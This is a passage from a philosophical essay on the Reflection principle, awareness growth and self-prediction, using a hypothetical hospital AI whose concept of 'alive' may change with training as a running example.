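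Van Fraassen defended Reflection against such examples in two ways. He imagines a scientist whose team has discovered that a dietary deficiency causes belief in philosophical materialism. The scientist isn't a materialist, but knows he will have this deficiency for the next five years. According to van Fraassen, he should promise to change his mind only for good reasons, rather than predict his conversion as he might predict that his hair will turn grey. If the deficiency is so severe that he can't keep the promise, what he says later won't express genuine opinions, and Reflection doesn't apply to it.

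Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, calls the second defence a "strange recourse". The first defence works better for a scientist than for an AI system, because a developer decides what the system learns next. The system would be making a promise on the developer's behalf.

Green and Hitchcock (1994), in *Reflections on Reflection*, treated the Reflection principle as a description of a mildly idealised agent. Briggs describes this agent, Rational Joe, as sometimes giving evidence too much weight and sometimes too little, and correcting himself whenever he notices. He expects the two kinds of error to cancel out, so he obeys Reflection without thinking himself infallible. Briggs objects that most people have worse habits than Joe and know it. Someone who suspects she will be drugged already has a reason to depart from the principle, even if nobody ever drugs her.

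### Correcting for an unreliable later self

Briggs's repair begins by adding conditions. An agent should obey Reflection if it is certain that everything it takes as evidence will be true, and that it will respond by conditionalizing. Since hardly anyone can be certain of that, Briggs also gives a version with a correction term:

P₀(A | Pₜ(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ

Here Dᵣ is the amount by which the agent expects a later credence of r to exceed what its evidence will support. Dᵣ is negative if the agent expects to be underconfident.

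Briggs uses Maher's example of Persi, a magician. Persi tosses a fair coin, and his friend is 90% sure that he knows how it landed. If he doesn't know, he will guess. He is so persuasive that if he tells her it was heads, she will be completely certain. By her present standards, her credence should then be only 0.95, which is 0.9 plus half of the remaining 0.1 to allow for lucky guesses. So Dᵣ is 0.05, and on the supposition that she will become certain of heads, her credence now should be 0.95. In the simplest version of the LSQ case, the correction cancels the whole effect of the drug, and the woman's credence that she can fly stays the same.

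The corrected formula follows from the probability calculus alone, so it holds for any coherent agent for which Dᵣ is defined. Its usefulness depends on how well the agent can estimate Dᵣ. A system about to be trained further would have to estimate how far the training would push its credences beyond what the evidence supports.

Briggs also explains why the bookmaker can make money from people who violate Reflection for good reasons. The bookmaker's profit depends on the later bet, which the woman will accept only if she has taken the drug. She can expect this without contradicting herself. She suspects only that she will become incoherent over time, which Briggs calls self-doubt and considers perfectly reasonable in such cases.

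The sixth kind of counterexample most resembles training. An agnostic is thinking of enrolling at William James University, where all the professors hold that people can choose what to believe. She expects that if she enrols, her credence that God exists will rise to 0.9. Briggs says that whether she should treat this as a reason to believe now depends on whether she thinks the university would ruin her standards of evidence, improve them, or do some of each. Further training on doctors' judgements could likewise make a system wiser or pass on the doctors' bad habits. The system would need to judge which was more likely before deciding how far to defer to its later self.

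Spohn leaves that judgement to the agent. If it thinks a change is for the better, it should defer to its later credences, but if it thinks the change is for the worse, its later self should defer to its earlier one, as someone drunk might defer to what she thought that afternoon. A developer could apply this by recording a system's credences before training, in case the training damages it.

### When only the word changes

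These repairs deal with later selves that are less reliable than earlier ones. Conceptual revision is a problem for Reflection even when the later self is better informed and reasons perfectly. Reflection compares an agent's credences in the same claim at two times, but a revision can change which claim, or proposition, a sentence expresses.

For much of the twentieth century, "a billion" in Britain usually meant a million million. In 1974 the government adopted the American usage, a thousand million. In 1973 a British teacher could truthfully say that the world had fewer than a billion people. She may have foreseen that she would reject that sentence two years later, but this gave her no reason to reject it in 1973, because she didn't expect to learn anything about the world's population.

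The hospital system is in the same position if its concept of "alive" covers any patient with a remaining sign of life and will later cover only patients whose brains keep some function. Suppose it already has both concepts, and knows the ventilated patient's condition:

| | Credence now | Credence later |
|---|---|---|
| "She has at least one sign of life." | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| "Her brain has some function." | 0.01 | 0.01 |
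| "She is alive." | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The system doesn't expect to change its mind about either of the first two claims, so it already satisfies Reflection. The drop in the last row occurs because the word "alive" switches from expressing the first claim to expressing the second. The earlier and later systems agree on every fact about the patient's body, and the earlier one has no reason to change its verdict today.

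The bookmaker can't profit from the drop either. Suppose the system pays $99 today for a ticket that pays $100 if the patient is alive at noon tomorrow. It adopts the new concept overnight, and in the morning it sells a ticket with the same wording for $1. At noon the patient's heart is still beating, but her brain has no function. The system collects $100 on the first ticket, which uses the old concept of "alive", and pays nothing on the second, which uses the new one, so it gains $2. If both tickets had used the same concept, their payouts would have cancelled and the system would have lost $98.

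The bookmaker might insist on using tomorrow's definition for both tickets. Today's ticket would then be a bet on brain function, and the system should pay only $1 for it.

A goal report also concerns what a system wants, and van Fraassen's betting story has a version about wants. A boy called Pierino values one block at three marbles, but knows that in a year he will value one marble at three blocks. He would sell three marbles for one block now and buy them back for nine blocks next year, leaving him eight blocks poorer. If this meant that he should adopt his later tastes today, a system that foresaw a change in its goal would have to make that change immediately.

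That conclusion is much less plausible for wants than for beliefs. A later credence is worth adopting now because the later self knows more about a fact that both selves are trying to get right. There may be no such fact about whether blocks are better than marbles. A ten-year-old who expects to prefer wine to lemonade at forty has no reason to start drinking wine. Pierino can plan for his later tastes by keeping his marbles, even if he would rather play with blocks this year.

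It isn't always obvious whether a foreseen change is one of belief or of meaning. Suppose the hospital system used "alive" for the single phenomenon that the 1981 presidential commission saw behind both heartbeat and brain function. If the system forecast that doctors would discover that ventilated patients lack this phenomenon, that would be evidence about this patient. Reflection would apply, and the system should call her dead now. But if its concept consists only of the three signs, the same forecast is only about how people will use the word.

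The reasons for the expected revision also matter. The Harvard committee redefined death partly to free hospital beds, and foreseeing a redefinition like that doesn't tell anyone more about a particular patient. If an AI system predicts that it will later call a patient dead, the hospital should ask whether the later system will disagree about her heart, her breathing or her brain, or only about what to call her condition.

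### Claims the agent cannot yet make

The system in the table could at least consider both claims before the revision, but a child who has not yet separated weight from density can't consider the claim that Styrofoam is less dense than wood. She therefore has no credence in it, not even a credence of zero, which would mean that she had considered the claim and was sure it was false. She could bet on whether her class will agree to the sentence next year, but that bet would be about her classmates rather than about density.

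Briggs states that the betting argument works only if the agent's credence in A is well defined both now and later. It isn't well defined now if the agent has yet to acquire a concept that A depends on, and it won't be later if the agent has dropped one by then. For example, an adult physicist who no longer has the child's idea of weight has no credence in the claim that the piece of Styrofoam "weighs nothing" as the child means it.

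Van Fraassen makes a similar assumption in a footnote, giving the agent a fixed field of propositions, and Spohn also uses a fixed set. Even logical inductors, formal reasoners that come to trust their later selves about mathematics, start with a language that can express every claim. An agent that expects to acquire new propositions needs a different rule, such as the Awareness Reflection principle that Steele and Stefánsson propose. Reflection itself can't give the child a credence about density, because she has nothing to average.

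## How an agent can plan for possibilities it cannot yet describe

Some economists, philosophers and computer scientists think an agent can plan for unknown concepts much as builders plan for unknown problems. Builders who renovate old houses often add ten per cent to their estimates for problems they can't name in advance. The problem may be a rotten beam or something they have never seen, but they know roughly how often problems occur and what they cost to fix. Similarly, the child who has no credence about density can still think it likely that her class will learn something about heavy things that she can't yet describe.

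### Refinement, expansion and the catch-all

Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in her present decision without gathering more evidence or thinking further. Her awareness grows when she recognises a possibility she couldn't take into account before. Early industrialists, who had no idea that their factories could change the climate, lacked awareness in this sense, and so does someone who forgets to consider her health when choosing a career. Steele and Stefánsson see no sharp line between these cases when it comes to making decisions. The cases do differ for forecasting, because a friend could remind the person choosing a career with one word, while the industrialists needed to learn some physics.

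Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, use a trip to the cinema to illustrate how awareness grows by refinement and by expansion. A filmgoer thinks tonight's film will be a thriller or a comedy, in French or German, which gives her four possibilities. If she then realises that the dialogue could be easy or hard to follow, each of the four divides in two. This refinement makes her descriptions longer ("a French thriller with easy dialogue"). If she realises instead that the film could be a drama, she adds a French drama and a German drama. This expansion adds possibilities without making the descriptions longer.

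An agent who suspects that her list of possible events is incomplete can leave room for what is missing. Steele and Stefánsson represent this by adding a column headed "??" to the table of events that she uses to compare her options. The column, which they call a subjective catch-all, stands for a broad class of events that she can't describe now but thinks she may be able to describe later. An agent who has never suspected that anything is missing has no such column.

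A catch-all resembles the vague events people consider in everyday planning. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work may allow for "some unusual road incident" without thinking specifically about collisions or swooping magpies. Unlike an agent with a catch-all, she could list the incidents if she wanted to, but both can give the vague event a probability and have a preference about it.

An outsider can use an agent's decision and her other estimates to infer how good or bad she thinks an option would be if her catch-all came true. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a plan to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Suppose a policy-maker rates the plan 10 points better than doing nothing, averaged over every event she can list, and gives the catch-all a probability of 0.1. The listed events then add 0.9 × 10 = 9 points in the plan's favour. If she still decides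 against it, she must think the plan would be more than 90 points worse than doing nothing if the catch-all came true, since a loss with a probability of 0.1 has to be larger than 90 to outweigh those 9 points.

This method doesn't work if she suspects that some unknown property divides every event on her list, because she then has no fully described case to compare the others with. The method also shows only that she has put a value on the unknown, not whether she had good reason to.

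### Keeping old beliefs in proportion

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient's fever comes from either an infection (probability 0.6) or a reaction to a drug (0.4). She then reads about a disease she had never heard of and gives it a probability of 0.2, which leaves 0.8 for the two old explanations. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities when a new one is added. The infection therefore gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the drug reaction gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the infection is still 1.5 times as likely as the drug reaction.

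Karni and Vierø call this reverse Bayesianism. If P is the agent's credence before her awareness grows and P⁺ is her credence afterwards, then for any two incompatible claims A and B that she already thought possible:

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Steele and Stefánsson's statement of the rule leaves out negations. The doctor's credence that the cause is *not* an infection rises from 0.4 to 0.52 because that possibility now includes the new disease, so the ratio of this credence to the credence in an infection can't stay the same.

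If this rule held generally, an agent could forecast quite a lot about her later beliefs. The doctor could predict today that, whatever new diseases she reads about, she will still think an infection is 1.5 times as likely as a drug reaction unless she gets new evidence about one of them. But she couldn't forecast the 0.2. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, point out that the rule doesn't fully determine the new probabilities and propose a further assumption to narrow them down.

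Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails whenever a new possibility favours one old possibility over another. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair rather than just being friends. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. You now have less reason to suspect an affair, and it would be odd to insist that an affair is still as likely relative to friendship as it was before.

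Refinement can have the same effect. Say the filmgoer thought a thriller and a comedy equally likely. When it occurs to her that films differ in how hard their dialogue is, she remembers that the cinema's owner has simple tastes, and gives easy dialogue a credence of 0.8. If she thinks that 70% of the films with easy dialogue are thrillers but only 20% of those with hard dialogue are, her credence in a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. The ratio has gone from 1:1 to 3:2. (The numbers are invented, but the example is Steele and Stefánsson's.)

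A defender could reply that she should have expected a simple film all along. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she had most of what she needed to infer this, but lacked the link between simple tastes and easy dialogue until her awareness grew. They also reject the suggestion that she first becomes aware of the new distinction, without changing her ratios, and then learns something about it, because they can't see what she would be learning from in the second step.

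Nineteenth-century physicists had opinions about whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving, and Einstein's theory changed those opinions. A defender of the rule could give another reply, which matters more for conceptual revision: the physicists' sentences about light expressed different claims once they had considered relativity, so no old ratio has changed, because the old claims are no longer under discussion. Steele and Stefánsson think this rescues the rule by making it uninteresting. From the physicists' point of view, they were asking the same question about light throughout, although their understanding of how it related to other questions changed.

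If the defender is right, the rule is little help to a forecaster. She can promise to keep the ratio of her probabilities for two claims, but not that her later sentences will still express those claims.

*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) gives a more cautious rule for when old beliefs constrain new ones. Suppose a patient thinks he has disease A with probability 1/2, and B or C with probability 1/4 each. His doctor tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that the patient's tests rule out C2. This news isn't evidence against A or B, so the ratio between their probabilities should stay at 2:1, and only C should become less likely. If the patient considers the variants equally likely, his new probabilities are 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1.

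Under Piermont's rule, the ratio between two credences may change only if the news rules out part of one of the possibilities being compared. If the filmgoer learned for certain that the dialogue was easy, her position would differ from the patient's. The news would rule out part of every possibility she had considered but would not rule out any of them entirely, so the rule would allow almost any new credences. Piermont calls this kind of learning a paradigm shift. He requires only that she still consider impossible whatever she considered impossible before.

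Philosophers and economists have kept trying to repair the older rule. Karni, with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), developed a version in which a discovery can rule out things the agent used to think possible. Schipper (2025) shows that an agent who is slightly less than fully confident in her credences may seem to violate reverse Bayesianism, because a new possibility can lead her to replace one whole set of credences with another. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that philosophers need an account of how the set of possibilities changes before they need a rule for spreading credence over it. Mahtani (2020), however, argues in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that no plausible restriction will save the rule, and that the right answer depends on the attitudes agents already have towards claims they are unaware of.

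### Shadow propositions

Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, explain how an agent can have an attitude toward a claim she has never thought of. They use shadow propositions, which stand in for claims she can't yet express. The agent considers some situations possible in which her list of claims is complete, and others in which a shadow proposition, which may be true or false, stands in for a missing claim. When she becomes aware of a new claim, she replaces a shadow proposition with it and rules out the situations that had no gap for it.

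In their example, someone watches another person behave strangely. If the observer is confident that he understands the situation, he will probably conclude that the other person is irrational. If he then discovers that he had overlooked something, he becomes less sure, even if he doesn't yet know whether it explains the behaviour.

Now put the hospital system in his place. It sees doctors switching off ventilators while patients' hearts are still beating, and wonders whether they are making a mistake. Suppose its credences are as follows:

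| | Credence | Chance that the doctors are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| The system knows every property of patients that matters | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| It is missing one | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The system's overall credence in a mistake is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Then a neurologist explains that a patient's brain can permanently stop working while her heart goes on beating. The system has learned nothing about any particular patient's brain, but it now knows that it was missing a property. The first row therefore drops out, and its credence in a mistake falls to 0.4, which changes the odds of a mistake from 4:1 to 2:3. This change violates reverse Bayesianism, though it seems quite reasonable.

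The system could also have forecast this fall in its confidence. Before it met the neurologist, it could have told the hospital, "If I turn out to be missing a relevant property, I will be much less sure that these doctors are wrong." It could have made this useful forecast without a concept of brain function. The shadow works like the later number words in Carey's account of counting, which a child can recite in order before learning what they mean.

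The system may still misunderstand the new claim when it arrives. If it was holding two shadow propositions, it has to decide which one the neurologist's claim replaces. Halpern and Piermont let it give one match a probability of α and the other 1 − α. But it can't choose α in advance, because it has nothing to match until it hears the claim. Halpern and Piermont also consider diners who have never heard of a restaurant grading system. If the diners assume a posted grade comes from a pass-or-fail system, a restaurant with an above-average B may do better to hide it. A hospital system could similarly mistake "brain death" for a deep coma.

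If an agent was certain that nothing was missing and then discovers that she was wrong, Halpern and Piermont's model places no constraints on what she should believe next. Any system that continues to learn therefore has good reason to assign some probability to its concepts being incomplete, however good they seem.

### Awareness Reflection

An agent also has to decide how much she would like or dislike what she can't yet describe. In *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, Steele and Stefánsson (2022) address this problem in reply to L. A. Paul's argument about parenthood. They treat a future parent as someone who expects her awareness to grow, and suggest that she ask how someone exactly like her but more aware would judge the outcome.

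Their principle, Awareness Reflection, extends van Fraassen's rule from credences in familiar claims to the values of outcomes the agent can't fully describe. Write f for an option, such as buying ventilators, E for an event, and f(E) for the outcome of choosing f if E happens. The event can be the catch-all. Let v be the agent's present value function, which gives each outcome a number, and v⁺ a value function she might have once her awareness has grown. The principle is:

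v(f(E) | v⁺) = v⁺(f(E))

On the left, the v⁺ after the bar means that she supposes she will later have that value function. If she supposes that her more aware self will value the outcome at 10, then on that supposition she should value it at 10 now.

She usually won't know which value function she will have. Suppose the hospital system thinks there is a 0.7 chance that it will later value the unlisted outcome of buying ventilators at 10, and a 0.3 chance that it will value it at −20. Its value for that outcome today should be the average:

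0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 7 − 6 = 1

So the system should treat the unknown outcome as slightly good, even though it has no idea what the outcome is.

Steele and Stefánsson allow this simple average only if the agent is sure that her awareness will grow and that she won't change in any other way. She must also not care which of the value functions she ends up with, and must expect her probabilities for the listed events and the catch-all to stay the same. If those probabilities might change together with her values, the simple average can be badly wrong.

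For example, suppose the system expects to give the unlisted event a probability of 0.1 if it comes to value the outcome at 10, but 0.3 if it comes to value it at −20. Its decision depends on the average of probability times value, which is 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.3 × (−20) = −1.1. With a constant probability of 0.16, the average of the two, the result would have been +0.16. The unknown now counts against buying ventilators because the system expects to consider the event more likely if it comes to value the outcome negatively.

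Steele and Stefánsson defend a more general version of their principle by arguing that someone who violates it can be led into a sure loss over a series of choices. The betting argument for Reflection is similar.

They hold that hardly any general rule limits how someone's beliefs may change when her awareness actually grows, but that strict limits apply to how she can expect them to change. The filmgoer may reasonably finish the evening with different odds on a thriller from those she started with. But before she leaves home, she can't reasonably keep her current odds while expecting that thinking harder will raise them on average. Once her awareness has grown, she can draw on considerations she wasn't aware of before, so her earlier opinions do little to constrain her later ones. Her expectations about the change, however, are all opinions she holds now, and those have to be consistent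 with one another.

These limits constrain how an agent's current valuation relates to the later values it expects, but not which probabilities it assigns to those values. An agent that expects later values of 10 and −20 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 satisfies the principle by valuing the outcome at 1. If the probabilities are reversed, it satisfies the principle by valuing the outcome at −11, and the principle doesn't favour either assignment.

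Steele and Stefánsson admit that the principle "may rarely be applicable". It applies only to later selves that are more aware and no worse in other ways, and only to value functions that the agent can entertain today. The second requirement is easier to meet for a single number than for a whole set of values. A childless woman who doesn't know what parenthood is like can still consider the possibility that she will rate it eight out of ten, but she can't consider how her ratings will differ between kinds of parenthood that she has no way to tell apart. So the principle is most useful for outcomes that an agent can pick out by a crude label, such as "whatever happens that isn't on my list".

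One suggestion is that a person could form her opinion of an outcome she cannot yet describe partly by watching people who are like her but already know more. An AI system might have an advantage. If its developer has already trained a successor, the system can ask the successor how good the outcome was and use the answer without understanding the reasons for it.

Training could change a system's values as well as its awareness, and the principle gives it no reason to adopt those new values. Steele and Stefánsson would have the agent set such futures aside and average only over those in which its growth makes it wiser. They say the agent surely has some confidence, "however little", that this will happen. If it has very little, though, the average leaves out what the agent will most likely become, and the hospital relying on the system would need to know about that too.

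### One value for any surprise

A less demanding approach does not require the agent to forecast her later values. In a 2017 paper on what they called awareness of unawareness, Karni and Vierø proposed that the value she assigns to the unknown could express her general attitude to encountering something new. Steele and Stefánsson regard this as "a far last resort" because it reduces everything she might discover to her feelings about being surprised.

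*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) builds this idea into a model of an agent who learns what causes what. It starts with an agent who leaves no room for surprise, illustrated by a story from British India. A governor offered a bounty for dead cobras, and local people began breeding cobras to collect it. In the model, the governor expects a result of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, so he introduces it. The actual result is −5. None of the causes he considered can explain why there are now more snakes, so he has to start again with a different picture of the situation.

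An agent who admits that her picture may be incomplete has three further things to work with:

- a chance of surprise for each action a, written ξ(a), where a surprise is something that none of her present models can explain;
- a single value v* for being surprised, whatever the surprise turns out to be;
- a rule, τ, for changing the chances of surprise after each observation.

She then values an action as follows:

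value of a = ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (expected payoff now + δ × value of the best action next time)

The number δ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much she cares about the future. If she has only one decision to make, that last term drops out.

Suppose an agent assigns a value of −20 to a surprise, meaning an outcome it cannot yet describe. Action A has a known value of 5 and a 0.1 chance of surprise, and action B has a known value of 4 and a 0.01 chance. Then A is worth 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5, and B is worth 0.01 × (−20) + 0.99 × 4 = 3.76. The agent should choose B, although A has the higher known value.

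How much this depends on v* is easy to check:

| Value of a surprise | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 2.5 | 3.76 |
| −6 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 3.96 |
| 20 | 6.5 | 4.16 |

For v*, she only needs to know whether a surprise would on average be worse than −6. The chance of a surprise matters just as much. With v* at −20, A would be the better choice if its chance of surprise were below about 0.05.

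The governor would have needed a good deal of doubt to reject the bounty. Even if he had correctly valued a surprise at −5 and expected none from leaving the snakes alone, he would have preferred the bounty unless he thought it had more than a one in four chance of causing a surprise.

Assigning the same value to every surprise is crude. A hospital that tries a new lunch menu and one that buys its first ventilators may both be surprised, but the surprises probably won't be equally serious. In Steele and Stefánsson's table, the catch-all can have a different value under each option, which is one reason to prefer the table when the agent has some basis for those values.

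The model also has a drawback for an agent who dislikes surprises. Halpern and colleagues describe an invented tribe who pray every morning because they believe the sun would otherwise not rise. The sun always rises after they pray, so they never find out they are wrong. An agent with a low v* can get stuck in a similar way. She avoids A because it might surprise her and chooses B, which never does, so her picture of the world doesn't change. A hospital system like this could keep using its concept of "alive" for years because it avoided the patients whose cases would have tested that concept.

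A surprise in this sense is also different from a conceptual revision. The governor already had the concepts of a cobra and of breeding, and had only failed to combine them. The ventilated patient needn't surprise the hospital system either. The system can have a complete causal account of her, including why her chest moves and her heart beats, and still have to revise the concept that decides whether she counts as alive. Estimating the chance of surprise would therefore miss a revision like the Harvard committee's to the extent that it came from a need for beds and organs.

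### Where the numbers come from

Halpern and colleagues leave open how an agent should arrive at her chances of surprise or change them. One answer comes from naturalists and geneticists, who have long wanted to know how likely the next specimen is to belong to a new species. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, applies their methods to an agent who can't describe what she will find. She can still label each kind of thing by when she first met it, and keep count. After T observations, k of which were of something new, one family of rules gives the chance that the next will be new as:

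(α × k + θ) / (T + θ)

θ reflects how much novelty she expected at the start, and α reflects how much past novelties make her expect more. The oldest rule of this family, which Augustus De Morgan published in 1838, sets α to 0 and θ to 1, so the chance is 1 / (T + 1). Someone who had tried action A nine times and action B ninety-nine times would get 0.1 and 0.01, the same chances as in the example above.

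The choice of α can greatly change the estimate. If twenty of the ninety-nine results of action B had been of new kinds, De Morgan's rule would still give a 0.01 chance that the next result is of a new kind. With α at 0.5, the chance would be (0.5 × 20 + 1) / 100 = 0.11.

These rules assume that every observation arises in much the same way, so the order in which new and old things appear doesn't matter. A hospital that has just bought ventilators can hardly assume this. Its experience with thousands of earlier patients is little help in predicting what the machines will do.

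The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin argue more generally that someone who has often become aware of things she had overlooked should infer that she is still overlooking some. Kyle Stanford makes a similar induction from the history of scientific theories. Steele and Stefánsson report that, for interventions in the environment, Grant and Quiggin add something like Murphy's law, that the unexpected is always bad. Steele and Stefánsson think an agent can do better by looking at decisions more like the one she faces. People who change careers, for instance, may find that surprises are sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad.

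But the agent has to use its present concepts to decide which past decisions count as similar. Suppose the hospital has bought 200 pieces of equipment over the years, and two of them led doctors to change how they classified patients. If the agent files the ventilators under "new equipment", their chance of causing a revision is 2 in 200, or 0.01. If it files them under "machines that take over a vital function", and only four of the 200 were such machines, including the two that led to revisions, the chance is 0.5. With −20 for a surprise, the earlier calculation for action A gives the purchase a value of 4.75 using the first figure and −7.5 using the second.

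With hindsight, the second class is clearly the right one, because ventilators caused trouble by keeping some functions going without others. Before the revision, the system had no particular reason to choose that class. Counting past novelties has the same weakness, because a system that sorts patients by heartbeat, breathing and responsiveness might record the first ventilated patient as one more unresponsive patient, without ever detecting that her condition was new.

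The induction is still useful despite this serious objection. The system could have used its old vocabulary to describe machines that take over a vital function. It can also test which way of grouping its past decisions would have given the best warning of earlier surprises. A rough grouping is sometimes enough. People who know nothing about the side effects of putting particles into the stratosphere still have reason to expect some that aren't on the list, because nobody has done it on that scale before. The induction gives better grounds for expecting a revision than for estimating its probability, and it is weakest where a new situation looks familiar in the old concepts.

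### Revisions that do more than add

De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that ordinary Bayesianism describes awareness growth particularly well. She rejects a common reason for building special models of it, namely that the ordinary theory would need catch-all propositions to describe someone who comes to consider a new claim, and that these propositions are defective. On her view, to grow in awareness is to become able to tell apart possibilities that one couldn't tell apart before, so all awareness growth is refinement. One could say that the filmgoer always left room for a film that was neither a thriller nor a comedy, and has now learned to pick out the dramas.

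Steele and Stefánsson would object that this may not be how it seemed to her. If she had never suspected that her list was incomplete, the thought of "some other kind of film" played no part in her planning. That objection is strong if the aim is to describe how an agent reasons, but weaker if the aim is to test a neural network from outside. A tester can check whether the network separates two kinds of patient before and after training, without asking whether it ever suspected there were two.

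Most of these models concern what happens when possibilities are added or divided. Some conceptual revisions do this, but others change the meaning of possibilities already on the list. An agent who adds a "??" column for unlisted events still has columns such as "the patient lives" and "the patient dies", and when she assigns them probabilities she assumes that she knows what they mean. The "??" column doesn't protect her if "the patient lives" comes to cover different patients. It also doesn't help the child whose concept of weight will split in two, because neither of the adult concepts is a subdivision of hers.

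The hospital system can at least describe that risk as an event, "my concept of 'alive' will change", and give it a probability. Suppose it thinks a wiser version of itself is equally likely to value keeping the ventilated patient's heart beating at 1, as it would for any living patient, or at 0. Awareness Reflection then gives a value of one half today. De Blanc's translation method could give the same figure, but as a final verdict rather than a record of the system's uncertainty. This value doesn't settle whether the patient is alive, which her family may ask, but it is enough for some decisions. If another patient who is certainly alive needs the same ventilator and would benefit as much from it, the system should give it to that patient.

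## The view that no system can fully model its own later self

A system can have every concept it will ever use and still be unable to predict its own later judgments. A chess player knows all the pieces and rules, but she can't say what she will play twenty moves from now. Suppose the hospital system already understands every proposed definition of death, and its developer is about to train it on thousands of doctors' decisions. The system needs no new concepts to forecast which definition it will use afterwards, but it is trying to predict something that it is part of.

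### An agent inside the world it models

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand. She can't store a complete model of that world because she is smaller than it, and the model would have to include her own reasoning.

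Most formal theories of rational agents describe someone like Alexei. The best known is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal agent, which considers every environment that a computer program could produce and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer program can carry out AIXI's reasoning exactly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second AIXI is therefore not among those the first one considers, so the theorems about AIXI's performance don't apply there.

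Demski and Garrabrant write that an embedded agent's later self is "just another part of the environment", so it raises a similar problem. An agent that learns by ruling out hypotheses needs the true one to be among them from the start. Without it, the agent's predictions can still be almost as good as those of its best hypothesis, but its credences may swing back and forth forever, and events it considers 70% likely may not happen 70% of the time. An agent with no accurate model of its later self has no guarantee that its forecasts about itself will avoid these problems.

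An agent too small to model the whole world can still have a complete description of its own program. Programmers have long known how to write a program that prints its own source code, and Demski and Garrabrant use the same trick in one of their examples. They also note that an agent could know the exact laws of physics and the world's starting state but be able to work out the consequences only roughly. A hospital system with access to its own weights and its developer's training plan would be in much the same position.

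### A forecast that makes itself false

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light, which any programmer could build. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and if they predict red, it flashes green, so no prediction they feed it will come true.

People could put an AI system in this position by how they react to its forecasts. Suppose the hospital asks the system to announce whether it will call the ventilated patient alive or dead after training. If it announces "dead", patients' families protest and the developer trains it to say "alive". If it announces "alive", managers complain about the shortage of ventilators and the developer trains it to say "dead". The argument is then short:

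1. The system announces a forecast, which is either "alive" or "dead".
2. Its later verdict is the opposite of whatever it announced.
3. So "alive" would be false, and "dead" would be false too.
4. The system therefore has no true forecast to announce.

More computing power wouldn't help. Ismael explains that the predictor can't get ahead of the device, because the device always receives the prediction before it acts. A consultant can predict correctly if she keeps her prediction from the device. If she works out that the system will announce "dead", she can write "alive" on a piece of paper and put it in her pocket.

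The system could also keep its forecast private, but it would have to hide the forecast from its later self as well. Ismael mentions a version of the puzzle by the philosopher Michael Scriven, in which nobody reveals the prediction and the device works it out from the same information the predictor has. A later self that remembers how it used to reason might be able to work out the forecast in the same way. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if two agents each try to predict the other by running the other's computation, they get stuck in an infinite loop.

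Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks the paradox shows only the obvious point that nobody can predict what they will do while acting to disprove the prediction. That seems right, and few developers would try to disprove every forecast their system made. But many would react to a forecast more mildly, and the system would have to allow for that reaction.

### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

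Economists faced this problem because people read economic forecasts and change their plans. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, argued that a public forecast can still come true. Their main condition is that people's reaction must be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

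Suppose the hospital system announces a forecast, p, of the credence it will have after training that patients like this one are dead. If p were 0, training would bring that credence to 0.8. The higher p is, the more counterexamples the worried developer adds to the training data, which lowers the later credence to 0.8 − 0.5p.

| Announced forecast | Later credence |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 |
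| 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.533 | 0.533 |

The system can find the forecast that comes true, called a fixed point, by setting the forecast equal to the outcome. If a forecast of p leads to an outcome of 0.8 − 0.5p, then p = 0.8 − 0.5p, so 1.5p = 0.8 and p is about 0.53.

If the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, and both are numbers between 0 and 1, at least one forecast will match the outcome it produces. The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the outcome minus the forecast starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. Because this difference changes continuously, it must equal zero somewhere along the way. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of several numbers at once.

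The red and green box has no fixed point because it has no option between red and green. A system that can announce only "alive" or "dead" has the same problem, which is a reason to let it announce a credence instead. Even then, there could be no fixed point if the developer's reaction changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose she adds counterexamples only when the forecast is above 0.5, and the later credence is 0.3 if she adds them and 0.8 if she doesn't. No forecast is correct, because every forecast up to 0.5 leads to a credence of 0.8 and every higher one leads to 0.3.

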